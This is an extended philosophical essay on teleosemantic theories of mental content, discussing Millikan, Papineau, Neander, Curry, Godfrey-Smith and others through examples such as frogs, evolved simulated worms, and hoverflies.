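Errors can also be very common. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, defends a consumer-based theory close to Millikan's, using the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Even if clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the eagle calls, the call means "eagle", not "eagle or cloud or aeroplane", because it spread as a result of the few occasions when there was an eagle. A monkey that looks up at a cloud only wastes effort. Success can also come by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool halfway there. Papineau denies that the monkey's false belief performed its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

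### Does selection settle what the signal means?

Fodor's best-known objection is that selected functions don't settle what a signal means. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are equally good for frogs. We can describe the mechanism's function either way, and if the signal's meaning depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

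A related difficulty arises even when flies and small dark things don't coincide. Neander's example is a population of antelopes in which selection favours a changed form of haemoglobin. The new form increases oxygen uptake, so the antelopes can climb to higher ground with richer pasture, eat better and leave more offspring. Selection favoured it for all of these effects. Likewise, selection favoured the frog's mechanism for responding to small dark things, for catching them, and for getting nutrients into the frog. We can't tell from the mechanism's function alone which of these steps the signal is about.

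Millikan and Neander each have an answer, because their rules single out one link, but they single out different links, and other philosophers have chosen others. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly", because flies are the natural kind that explains why being small and dark so often went with being nutritious. Shea replies with the example of a rainforest frog that spawns in pools of water, almost all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants, and the plants explain why these signs occur together. But eggs laid in a pool elsewhere would do just as well, so Shea thinks the frog represents water.

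Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that Shea's own choice reflects what theorists find convenient. Flies, small dark things and nutritious flying objects all make the cells fire. Each of these relations is objective, and Egan sees nothing in the world that makes one more direct than the others. "Nutritious" gives the neatest explanation only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. She concludes that the correlations are explanatory on their own and that content is a useful gloss on them.

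Shea holds that explanatory relations are objective, and that a theory of content may assume this as other sciences do. He can also point out that the frog's task isn't up to us, because catching inedible things did not help frogs leave more offspring. This seems right, and it shows that getting food mattered, but not that a signal must mean whatever gives the shortest explanation of getting food. Egan disputes that last step.

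One can also accept that the frog's signal has no single exact meaning. Karl Bergman argues that this indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness than a complete lack of meaning, and that it would explain why philosophers keep disagreeing about the case. He also thinks there are good reasons to expect that human beliefs and desires don't share it. If he is right, the frog is a poor test, and the theories should be judged by how well they handle human thoughts.

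### From signals to beliefs and desires

Papineau extends the method to human thoughts by starting with desires. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book *Philosophical Naturalism*, he holds that a desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. Selection has favoured the ability to form that type of desire because the desire had that effect. This selection may happen through learning, so these desires need not all be innate.

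Papineau uses Neander's notion of a specific function to explain why a desire for water isn't a desire for survival, even though it also tends to keep its owner alive. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. A heart that pumps has performed its specific function even if the lungs fail to add oxygen to the blood. Likewise, a desire for water has performed its specific function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing any good.

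A belief helps to produce whatever result the accompanying desire is for, rather than a particular result of its own. It succeeds if a certain condition holds in the world, and that condition is what makes the belief true. Suppose the woman running for the bus wants to be on it, and one of her beliefs sends her to the stop by the church. The content of that belief is that the bus leaves from there, because that is the condition under which going there will get her onto the bus.

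Her run depends on other beliefs too, such as a belief about where the church is. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and compares them. If actions based on beliefs $A$ and $B$ succeed when $p$ and $q$ hold, and actions based on $A$ and $D$ succeed when $p$ and $r$ hold, then $A$ is the belief that $p$. But true beliefs still don't guarantee success. The bus may break down, and walking requires gravity, about which she may have no beliefs.

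Some false beliefs seem to be useful because they are false. Selection may have disposed people to believe before a battle that they won't be hurt, since those who believe it don't flinch. If the belief's purpose is to be present even when they will be hurt, a theory that derives content from purpose appears to give it the wrong truth condition. Papineau replies that the belief has two purposes. One is special to this belief, and is to get people to fight, whatever their desires. The other, shared by all beliefs, is to satisfy the believer's desires. A coward who wants above all to stay unhurt, and who fights because he believes he is safe, will get what he wants only if the belief is true.

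New desires are harder to explain. Someone may want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, though no such desire has been selected for anything. People also want sunny weather, which their desire can't bring about. Papineau could say that simpler beliefs and desires give content to the concepts they contain, and that people combine these concepts in new ways. This is plausible for the iPhone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet worked out this answer in enough detail to be fully convincing.

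Dretske came to hold that only learning gives a state the kind of content that can explain behaviour. Suppose a rat has an inner state that occurs when a light is on, and pressing a lever brings food only when the light is on. Through reward, the state comes to control the pressing because it indicates the light, so what it indicates helps to explain why the rat presses the lever. The frog's signal may well represent something, but on this view its content doesn't explain why this frog snaps, since the frog inherited the connection between signal and tongue. Dretske's theory therefore fits beliefs, which people mostly acquire by learning, better than it fits the frog example that the rival theories concentrate on.

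### The extra premise

All of these theories assign content to internal states. To apply them to "she believes that the bus leaves from the church", one has to add a premise:

> When we say in everyday life that someone believes or desires something, we are referring to an internal representation, and what we say is true only if the person has such a representation with the stated content.

Papineau takes this premise from causal-role functionalism, his starting point in the 1993 chapter, which treats beliefs and desires as internal causes that come between perception and behaviour. Facts about selection don't establish it. Anyone who accepts it can use selected functions to explain what these causes are about. Papineau offers the resulting account as a claim about the actual world only, which is also his reply to Swampman. But someone who thinks "she believes" describes how a person is disposed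 to act and reason could accept the whole theory of the frog's signal and still deny that it applies to beliefs.

Cognitive science gives the premise limited support. As Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation*, cognitive scientists often explain how a system manages a task by supposing that it contains entities that stand for other things. The success of these explanations is a reason to believe in internal representations, but it doesn't show that the bystander at the bus stop was talking about them. Shea therefore limits his theory, setting aside beliefs, desires and conscious states as harder cases.

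Not every internal representation can be a belief. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, even bacteria, and few people would say that bacteria have beliefs. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, by contrast, deny that simple minds have any content. A brain-centred account of everyday attributions therefore has to explain which representations are beliefs, as well as what they are about.

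The contents may not match either. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red triggers. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that a place is free of snorf, and no kimu represents red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. An observer would naturally say that they want to see red things, and might add that they know nothing about snorf.

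Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. That may be true, but it does not seem to be the kimu's reason, as the flag example shows. Under Neander's rule, the state means "red", which agrees with the everyday description here. But the rule applies only to perception, and a theory that bases content on causes can't cover a thought about tomorrow, because tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about it.

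### Worms with evolved brains

One way to support the extra premise is to find a case in which an everyday explanation correctly predicts what is inside. Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, claim to have found one. They simulated a nematode worm, *C. elegans*, which finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. The real worm has two sensors in its head, but they are too close together for it to find the right direction by comparing them, so in effect it has one sensor.

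With one sensor, the worm can detect how strong the chemical is at its own location, but not in which direction it gets stronger. Mandik and colleagues compare this to walking in thick fog. A person who can see only how dense the fog is around them can still get out by remembering how dense it was a moment ago and turning round if it has become thicker. So the everyday explanation of such a feat includes a perception and a memory.

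An earlier mathematical model by Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery suggests why memory would help. They trained a network of five artificial neurons to steer a simulated worm, and extracted from it a rule of this form, where $c$ is the concentration at the sensor:

$$\text{turning rate} = b + k_0 c + k_1 \frac{dc}{dt} + k_2 \frac{d^2c}{dt^2} + \dots$$

When they kept only the constant $b$ and the term for the present concentration, the worm swam in circles around its starting point. When they added the term for the rate of change, it found its way to the food. Mandik and colleagues thought this did not explain how a network obtains the rate of change, and guessed that it uses recurrent connections, which feed signals back into the network and so preserve a trace of earlier input.

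They tested the guess with software for simulating artificial creatures. They fixed the worms' bodies and the layout of the networks by hand, and let mutation alter only the strengths of the connections. One part of each network produced the swimming movement, and another part steered. They compared three kinds of steering network. In the fully recurrent kind, one sensory neuron, three intermediate neurons and one output neuron were all connected to each other. Fitness was the total distance a worm travelled in its lifetime, so selection favoured worms that swam fast and found food, which kept them alive for longer. They ran four populations of each kind for 240 million steps of the program.

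| Steering network | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a sensor | Worms moved towards the food and stayed near it |
| Recurrent, without a sensor | Worms swam fast but found food only by bumping into it |
| Feed-forward (no recurrent connections), with a sensor | The sensor gave worms no advantage |

Only worms with both a sensor and recurrent connections evolved to find food. Mandik and colleagues conclude from this that activity in the sensor represents the present concentration and that the recurrent signals represent the past one. They also claim, more generally, that when we attribute content in everyday explanations of such behaviour, we are tracking real relations between inner states and the world. One relation is carrying information, by which they mean that an inner state correlates causally with an outer one. The other is a match in structure, so that higher activity corresponds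 to higher concentration. They argue that evolution could hardly produce the first without the second.

The comparison is good evidence that these worms needed recurrent connections. The connections' role as a memory is inferred from the failure of the feed-forward worms, and the inference would be stronger if the researchers had also recorded the recurrent signals and shown that they vary with past concentration. The result also doesn't favour any of the three rules for the frog. Selection explains how the worms came to have their inner states, but Mandik and colleagues define content by information and structure, and never mention what the states are for.

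Their definition is hard to apply to more complicated attributions. A child can be afraid of a monster under the bed, but no inner state can correlate with a monster that doesn't exist. Mandik and colleagues suggest that apparent representations of things that don't exist have no content and affect behaviour only through their physical properties. If so, fear of a monster and fear of a ghost can't differ in content, though we expect them to lead to different behaviour.

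Even for the worm, the everyday explanation may or may not refer to the mechanism. Someone who says that the worm remembers how strong the chemical was may be referring to a signal in its recurrent connections. Or they may mean only that the worm steers by how the concentration has changed, which would be true whatever the mechanism.

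## Do everyday attributions describe the whole organism or a state of its brain?

On a whole-organism account, everyday mental terms describe an organism's capacities and conduct. To say that a woman believes the bus leaves from the church is to say how she is disposed to behave. For example, she will run there, send other people there and be surprised if no bus comes. On a brain-centred account, the remark is true only if her brain contains a representation with that content. Both accounts can appeal to selected functions, but the first assigns them to the organism's capacities and the second to representations in its brain.

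The two sides disagree about which item has the function that makes the woman's state a belief. Brain-centred theorists give that function to an inner representation, and whole-organism theorists give it to one of her capacities or a pattern in her conduct. The phrase "whole organism" can blur this disagreement because it may also concern who has the belief, what natural selection acted on, or where the mechanism lies, and the two sides can agree about all of these. The woman has the belief, even if she has it because of something in her brain, just as the person, not the infected blood, has malaria. Natural selection acts on organisms, since whole animals survive and breed, but biologists still give the function of pumping to the heart. The mechanism that gets her to the church is largely in her brain, which a whole-organism theorist need not deny.

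### Can a brain believe anything?

Neuroscientists often write that the brain knows, decides or guesses. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) object that only the whole organism can do these things. They call attributing them to a part the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Similarly, flying is an entirely mechanical process, but the aeroplane does it rather than its engines.

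Bennett and Hacker start from how we tell that someone has a belief. A small child sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, which shows that she thinks it is there. No part of her brain can go and look for the cat, or look puzzled if it has gone. Bennett and Hacker conclude that it makes no sense to say that part of her brain believes this, even in Daniel Dennett's weaker sense, in which brain parts "sort of" believe things. They call the brain the vehicle of the child's abilities. She needs the right neural structures to look for the cat, but those structures are not her abilities. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that the mistake is to apply a predicate to the wrong thing, which isn't strictly a fallacy because it is not an argument.

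In *2. The Evidence*, a post about her book *Pieces of Mind*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor objects that a whole and its parts can do the same thing. Planets rotate, and so do atomic nuclei, an example she takes from Sober. So being part of a person doesn't by itself rule out a brain's thinking. But Bennett and Hacker allow that a person's leg can hurt, and their case against thinking brains depends on what counts as a sign of thought, not on a general rule about parts and wholes.

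Figdor also argues that mathematical models supply the evidence they think is missing. Roger Ratcliff developed his drift-diffusion model to describe people making simple choices, such as whether a stimulus matches a sample. In the model, a person spends part of the time before a response taking in the stimulus and preparing to press a key, and the rest gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold and they decide. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. The model also fits fruit flies' decisions, and researchers have linked differences in the speed and accuracy of these decisions to mutations in a family of genes associated with cognitive deficits in humans.

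We credit other people with mental states because they behave as we do. Figdor argues that if a model of our decision-making also fits flies, we should credit flies with decision-making too, unless we have reason to think we are unique. People may learn what deciding is from the human case, but Figdor argues in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that this doesn't make humans the standard for what really counts as deciding.

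However, a mathematical model can fit things that have little else in common. Figdor herself mentions the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey, $y$ is the number of predators, and the other letters are constants. Prey multiply until predators eat them, and predators die out without prey. Researchers have applied the model to cod and sharks, to rabbits and foxes, and to jobs and wages, where there is no predation. So when the drift-diffusion model fits a fly or a group of neurons, we still have to ask whether anything is weighing evidence. The fly's behaviour helps to answer this, because the fly goes one way or another depending on what it has detected, whereas a group of neurons has no such behaviour. Figdor accepts that a good fit is only prima facie evidence. In *4. The Technical View,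 and Summing Up*, she says the strongest rival to her position is the view that scientists use these words literally but to refer to something different.

A brain-centred account of everyday attributions could be true whether Bennett and Hacker or Figdor is right. If Bennett and Hacker are right, its defenders can say that the woman has the belief and that a representation in her brain makes this true. If Figdor is right that brains make decisions, a bystander who says "she decided to run" might still be talking about the woman's decision and not her brain's.

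### Functions for capacities

Whole-organism accounts face a more serious difficulty. On the standard theory, selected functions belong to traits, such as hearts, and the woman herself is not a trait that spread through a population. Her traits have selected functions, but she as a whole was not selected to do anything, so her belief can't be defined by what she was selected to do.

The natural solution is to assign the function to a capacity, such as the capacity to flee from predators, or to a pattern of conduct. Millikan, for one, thinks behaviour itself can have biological purposes. Biologists also treat behaviour as something that evolves. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, credits this approach to Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, who founded the modern study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked the same four questions about a behaviour as about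 any other trait: what mechanism produces it, how it helps the animal survive, how it develops in the individual, and what its evolutionary ancestry is.

The capacity to flee and the neural mechanism behind it can have different evolutionary histories. This matters because a brain-centred theorist may argue that the capacity spread only because a mechanism for fleeing spread, and that the two therefore have the same function. As Figdor explains, traits at different levels evolve at different rates, and shared ancestry at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Mammals and flies inherited the gene *Pax-6* from a common ancestor and use it in building their eyes, but their eyes do not descend from a common ancestral eye. Similarly, a lineage might keep the capacity to flee while the circuits behind it changed. The benefits of fleeing would then explain why the capacity lasted through several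 mechanisms. This would be a good reason to give the capacity its own function, though it wouldn't show that people refer to the capacity when they say that an animal is afraid.

Figdor argues that comparisons of capacities between species should rest on shared ancestry, as comparisons of body parts do in comparative anatomy. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are the same kind of tooth despite their different uses. By that standard, two species that evolved fear separately would not share a trait, even if their fear had the same function. A teleofunctionalist who wants to say that both are afraid has to group traits by function across separate lineages.

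### Beliefs and colours

If capacities and patterns of conduct can have selected functions, we need a reason to think that everyday attributions describe those capacities and patterns. Curry (2021) offers one for belief in *How Beliefs are like Colors*. He distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He argues that we shouldn't confuse the two, though he doesn't deny that the inner states exist.

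Curry starts with colour. Surfaces that reflect different percentages of the light at each wavelength can look exactly the same colour, and one surface can look different to different viewers. This is a problem for the view that a surface's colour is the percentage of light it reflects at each wavelength. In the 2010s, a photograph of a striped dress became famous because about 60% of people saw it as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black. A crocus that looks purple to us probably looks yellowish to a bee. Some philosophers conclude that colour is a relation between surfaces and perceivers. Curry compares being coloured to being nutritious. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for people, so its chemistry alone doesn't determine whether it is food. He says that his argument about belief doesn't depend on this view of colour being true.

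He then looks for a similar mismatch, in both directions, between attributed beliefs and states of the believer. For brain states, he relies on Putnam's familiar arguments that people with different brain states can share a belief, and that people in the same brain state can have different beliefs if their surroundings differ.

Computational states are harder to rule out, because a computational description ignores what the brain is made of. Curry imagines three people in a café who represent a mug of hot coffee differently. Mo, the barista, represents it as a Guatemalan French Roast at 196°F in a mug by a local potter. Delia, a distracted customer, registers only a nice dark roast that is hot enough to warn her son about. Her three-year-old son, Roger, thinks any drinking vessel is a mug and has only a rough idea of heat. Their representations lead to different thoughts and feelings. Only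 Mo is proud of the temperature, and only Roger infers that every cup and glass in the café is full of scary hot coffee. Yet we can truly say that all three believe there is hot coffee in the mug.

In the other direction, Curry argues that a belief may have no single computational state behind it. His example is his belief that he can help himself to a certain brand of coffee in a university lounge on weekday mornings. This belief draws on representations of coffee, permission, weekday mornings and the route to the lounge, and there is little reason to group these together apart from the belief itself. The example shows that beliefs and computational states may not match one to one, but it doesn't show the same state underlying different beliefs.

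Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit avoid these problems by identifying beliefs with patterns of dispositions in the whole person, whatever their internal causes. This brings them close to a whole-organism account. Curry replies that they still need a way to decide which dispositions matter. Delia is disposed to blow on her coffee and also to sneeze if someone puts daisies next to it, but only the blowing has anything to do with believing that the coffee is hot. An inner state, a purpose, or the way people ordinarily attribute the belief might unite the relevant dispositions. Jackson and Pettit choose ordinary practice, but hold that it picks out states that exist independently of anyone's attributions.

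Against this, Curry adapts a story of Dennett's about Ella, a severely depressed woman. Two people who know her, Brown and Jones, disagree about whether she believes she ought to end her life. Brown takes what she says at face value and thinks she does. Jones is convinced that evolution has made such a belief impossible, so he thinks she is confused about what she believes. They agree about all her dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well. Curry concludes that Ella really believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones, just as the dress really is different colours for different viewers.

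This is hard to accept, because it seems more likely that Jones has a false theory and explains away whatever conflicts with it. Curry allows other responses, for example that there is no fact about what Ella believes, or that a community's common sense decides it. His argument depends on her dispositions not settling the question. But a brain-centred theorist who appeals to selected functions can also use the history of her inner state, which might determine what she believes even if Brown and Jones have no way of finding out.

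### Beliefs as signals to other people

Curry recognises that teleofunctionalism can avoid these problems. The inner states of Mo, Delia and Roger could differ a great deal and still serve the same purpose, just as the history of Ella's state could settle what she believes. He therefore argues from the teleofunctionalist's own starting point:

1. A mental state belongs to the kind it does because of its selected function.
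2. Selection favoured inner representations because they helped animals deal with their surroundings, long before anyone attributed beliefs.
3. Selection favoured the patterns of action, thought and feeling that people recognise as beliefs because these made people understandable to others.
4. So attributed beliefs and inner representations have different functions and are different kinds of thing.

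For the third step, he relies mainly on Tad Zawidzki's theory of how human social understanding evolved. Knowing what others believed was useful, for instance when a mother had to choose whom to trust with a baby. Being understandable was also useful, because people were more willing to share food and childcare with someone whose behavior made sense to them. Imitation, teaching and pressure to conform made people more alike, which made it easier to attribute beliefs to them. Better attribution in turn made teaching and imitation more effective.

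Curry compares this to the evolution of red fruit. Primates probably evolved colour vision partly to find fruit among leaves, and plants benefited when animals ate the fruit and spread the seeds. In his view, selection favoured how the fruit looked to primates, not its chemistry, although the chemistry had to change too.

On this account, a pattern in the organism's conduct, thought and feeling has a selected function, as a whole-organism account requires. The function of the woman's belief about the church would be to make her understandable to bystanders and to herself, not to get her to the bus, because her inner states do that.

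The evolutionary premise is uncertain. Curry admits that nobody knows exactly what led humans to attribute beliefs, and his argument would not meet Proust's demand for a documented history of selection. He also has doubts about defining beliefs by their evolutionary history, and is arguing about what people who define them that way should conclude.

The fourth step also needs more support, because one thing can have two functions. Feathers keep a bird warm and may also attract a mate. Selection could favour a fruit's red look only by favouring the pigments that produced it, so looking red could be a function of the pigments. Similarly, an inner representation that originally guided behaviour might also have gained the function of making its owner understandable. Curry can answer that different inner states produce the same pattern and that other people respond to the pattern. That is a reason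 to distinguish the pattern from the inner states, but he leaves open whether a person's inner states determine all the beliefs attributed to that person. Dretske suggested a comparison with money. A banknote's physical properties may reliably show what it is worth, because a government has ensured that they do, but being worth twenty dollars is not a physical property.

Curry's account has trouble with other animals too. He says that a bat and an owl can both believe there is a mouse in the grass. But we have no reason to think selection favoured bats whose behaviour made sense to people who attribute beliefs. So if a belief must have the function of making its owner understandable, bats have no beliefs. Curry could instead require only that an animal's behaviour fit a pattern we recognise. Bats could then have beliefs, but selected functions would no longer play a part in the definition.

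### Aiming at things without representing them

Curry allows for inner representations, but Hutto and Myin deny that simple organisms have inner states with content. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2021) sets out their view and defends teleosemantics against it. Hutto and Myin accept that selection gave the frog's inner states the function of guiding its responses to flies, and that this directs the frog at flies. But in their view, none of these states represents flies as being a certain way, because content depends on social practices, such as making claims to other people. If they are right, "the frog is after that fly" can be true because of what the animal is directed at, even though nothing inside it has content.

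Hutto and Myin hold that a state with content must be capable of being true or false and must represent its object under a particular description. They argue that correlations and functions can't give a state either feature. Smoke correlates with fire but isn't true or false, and it is unclear why merely having the function of correlating with something would make a state true or false.

Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't build content out of correlations. A honeybee's dance guides other bees to food. Dancers and watchers evolved together, and the dance is supposed to correspond to the location of food because that correspondence makes the watchers' response successful. A dance that sends them to an empty field is false. A dance can also be true by accident, if the dancer makes a mistake that happens to match where food is. Smoke can't be false, because it wasn't produced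 for anyone to use. The reply protects Millikan's theory, but Mann and Pain concede that Neander's and Dretske's theories are closer to what Hutto and Myin attack.

The bee dance also helps answer an objection from Bennett and Hacker, who argue that brains can't contain coded information because a code requires people to agree on its conventions. The dance corresponds to the location of food even though bees never agreed on any conventions. Brains may not contain information in the way that books do, but brain-centred theories need only the kind of correspondence that the dance has.

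John Haugeland doubted that biology could account for real error. He imagined a species of bird that has come to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies in its environment are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland argued that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal member of the species responds this way. In his view, real representation requires a commitment to objects that behave consistently. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might rest on selected functions, including those that come from learning or culture. Millikan's theory suggests a simpler answer. If the function of the avoidance mechanism is to keep birds from eating poison, its signal means something like "poisonous", and the signal is false when a bird avoids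 a harmless striped butterfly.

Some people think content must include a description because of cases like this one. Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died, and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. Both beliefs are true in the same circumstances, so truth conditions alone don't explain why his mood changes. Mann and Pain use Millikan's idea of a "unicept", an inner structure that collects what someone knows about one thing. Fred has two unicepts for the same man, and only one is connected to what he knows about his neighbour. This explains why the two beliefs affect him differently even though they have the same content, so a theory of content doesn't have to include descriptions.

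If this is right, brain-centred theorists have to add to their account of everyday attributions. Most people would say that at breakfast Fred didn't yet believe that Clemens had died, although he already had a belief with that content. So an everyday attribution may depend on the unicept involved as well as the content. A whole-organism theorist can distinguish the beliefs by what Fred is prepared to do, since at breakfast he still expected to meet Clemens in the street.

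Mann and Pain worry that part of the dispute is only verbal. Both sides agree about how the frog's mechanism works and what it is for, but Hutto and Myin refuse to call the presence of a fly a truth condition. Whole-organism accounts don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. On these accounts, everyday attributions describe capacities and conduct, which could be true even if the brain contains many representations with content.

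### Does everyday practice choose between them?

Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, argues that everyday attributions do not by themselves commit us to any view of what is inside the head. He compares folk psychology to a scientific model, an imagined structure that scientists use to understand something real. Scientists can construe the same model differently. One may use it only to make predictions, while another may treat it as a map of how the real system works inside. In everyday life, people combine beliefs, hopes and fears into a profile of someone and consider what a person like that would do. They can do this well without deciding how the profile matches what is in the person's head.

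He thinks the construal changes with the situation. A driver who wonders whether the car ahead wants to turn left usually cares only about what it will do next. A court that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired a fatal shot wants to know what was going on inside him. The construal can also change during a conversation. In April 2003, a US marine applied for conscientious objector status because he didn't want to kill people, though he had joined the previous autumn, when war with Iraq was already likely. People who ask what he was thinking when he joined may at first be asking loosely about his reasons, then want to know what thoughts he actually had.

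Brain-centred accounts need the extra premise that everyday attributions refer to inner representations. If Godfrey-Smith is right, that premise holds at most for some uses, and everyday attributions don't always describe capacities and conduct either. He also suggests that philosophers who say they are analysing the concept of belief or intention are often adding to the model. If so, a definition in terms of selected functions would be a proposal about how to use the model, and theorists would have to defend it by showing what it explains.

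A drawback of Godfrey-Smith's view is that many everyday attributions have no definite truth conditions. Daniel Stoljar pointed out to him that people might use a sentence in many ways even if its truth conditions are always the same. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible, but thinks his view takes the variety of uses at face value.

Even drivers seem to care about more than predicting what other cars will do. Suppose someone says that the driver ahead wants to turn left, and the car does turn left, but only because the driver swerved to avoid a dog. The prediction was right, but most people would still say the attribution was wrong. A brain-centred theorist can explain this by saying the driver had no inner state representing a left turn as a goal. A whole-organism theorist can say that the driver was not prepared to turn left, and would have gone straight on if the road had been clear.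 Both explanations fit what people say, so we can't tell from everyday practice which account is right.

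## Can an intention be a biological purpose?

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that ordinary human intentions are a kind of biological purpose. On this view, a woman's intention to catch a bus has a purpose in the same sense as her heartbeat does, although producing the intention took much more learning and reasoning.

Millikan reaches this view through a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's work. Suppose someone understands the word "plus" but has only added numbers below 57. If we ask her for 68 plus 57, the right answer is 125, because that follows from what she has always meant by "plus". But her past sums also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Some fact must make it true that she meant plus and not quus.

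The instructions that someone once gave herself can't settle which rule she means to follow, because they need interpreting too, as would any instructions for interpreting them. Her dispositions can't settle it either, because people are disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add. Intentions raise the same puzzle, since someone can succeed or fail at what she intends in circumstances she never thought about. Millikan answers that meaning to follow a rule is a matter of having a purpose. She holds that we don't represent our most basic purposes to ourselves at all, and she takes her model for such purposes from an insect.

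### The hoverfly's rule

Male hoverflies of many species spend much of the day hovering in one place, ready to dart after any female that flies past. A male doesn't fly straight at her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line, so as to meet her further along her path. He can do this with very little information, because females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed. He first sees each one from roughly the same distance, about 0.7 metres, and she will be flying at about 8 metres per second. His own acceleration hardly varies either. So the right turn depends only on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. Millikan takes the rule from biologists who studied these chases:

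$$\text{turn} = \theta - \tfrac{1}{10}\,\omega \pm 180^\circ$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the image from the centre of his view, in degrees, and $\omega$ is the speed at which that angle is changing, in degrees per second. Suppose that the image is 60° to his right and moving further right at 100° per second. One-tenth of 100 is 10, so the turn is

$$60^\circ - 10^\circ - 180^\circ = -130^\circ$$

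and he turns 130° to the left. (Adding 180° instead gives a turn of 230° to the right, which leaves him facing the same way.)

He almost certainly doesn't calculate this. According to Millikan, he still has the purpose of following the rule, because he inherited a mechanism that spread by making his ancestors turn in this way and so catch females. The mechanism also makes males conspicuous to predators, but that doesn't help explain why males have it. A blind male has the same purpose, though he never turns after anything. If a gust of wind blows a male round to the correct angle, his turn matches the rule by accident and he hasn't followed it.

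Millikan then gives a hoverfly version of quus. Suppose no female has ever flown past at an angle that made her image move at between 500° and 510° per second. Every successful chase then fits both the plain formula and a version with an exception, in which the male does nothing at those speeds. Millikan replies that the exception plays no part in explaining why ancestral males caught females. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the lining, and its color is irrelevant. So the purpose is to follow the plain formula, including at speeds no hoverfly has ever encountered.

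Millikan goes further and supposes that a blind spot prevents every male from reacting at those speeds. Even then, she says, their purpose is to follow the plain formula, and they all fall short of it. This is harder to accept, because Neander's principle about the frog, that selection can't favour a sensitivity no ancestor possessed, suggests that their purpose doesn't cover speeds they can't react to. The reply about explanation also assumes that the exception really is an added complication, and not just something our language makes awkward to state. Millikan acknowledges this assumption, which she thinks rests on a difference between natural and artificial properties. She takes that difference from common sense and doesn't try to prove it.

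The rule is a biological hypothesis that may not hold for every species or setting. Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues (2023), in *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets*, filmed males of one species chasing beads in a one-metre Plexiglas box. The speed of a male's opening turn didn't depend on how fast the bead's image was moving, although field work had found that it did. But the study measured how fast the males turned, not how far, so it doesn't directly test the formula. The beads also moved no faster than 2 metres per second, and the males accelerated much less than they do outdoors. If the formula is wrong, Millikan would have to attribute a different rule to the fly, but her argument about purposes could stay the same.

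The mechanism spread because following the formula led males to obey a further rule, "If you see a female, catch it". Millikan calls the formula a proximal rule, because it concerns what happens at the fly's retina, and the rule about females a distal one, because it concerns things outside the fly. A healthy male nearly always follows the formula, but he often fails to catch a female. He can follow the formula perfectly while chasing a pebble or a distant bird, and wind or an unwilling female can also defeat him. His behaviour fits the rule "chase everything of about the right apparent size" much better than the rule about females, but only catching females helped his ancestors to breed. Male houseflies have the same distal purpose but achieve it differently, by steering towards the female as she moves.

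### An intention nobody has had before

All males of the hoverfly's kind share its purpose. But suppose a woman intends to book the 7.40 flight to Lisbon on Friday to see her sister. None of her ancestors intended to do this, and perhaps nobody else ever will.

Millikan points out that the hoverfly already has new purposes in a sense. The male in the example had the purpose of turning 130°, and he would have had it even if no hoverfly had ever seen an image in exactly that position and moving at that speed. Rats can acquire more lasting purposes. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something later refuses anything that tastes the same. If it eats soap and then falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, though perhaps no rat has had that purpose before. The rat inherits a general rule for avoiding tastes, and its experience determines which tastes it avoids.

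The woman's intention gets its purpose as a derived function, just as new beliefs and desires do. It comes from an inherited capacity for working out what to do. Selection kept this capacity at least partly because it led people to make and carry out plans, some of which had useful results. Its general function is to produce a representation of something to be done and let that representation guide conduct until the person has done it. The woman's desire to see her sister and her belief about Friday's flights lead to a representation of her booking the 7.40, which therefore has the function of getting her to book it.

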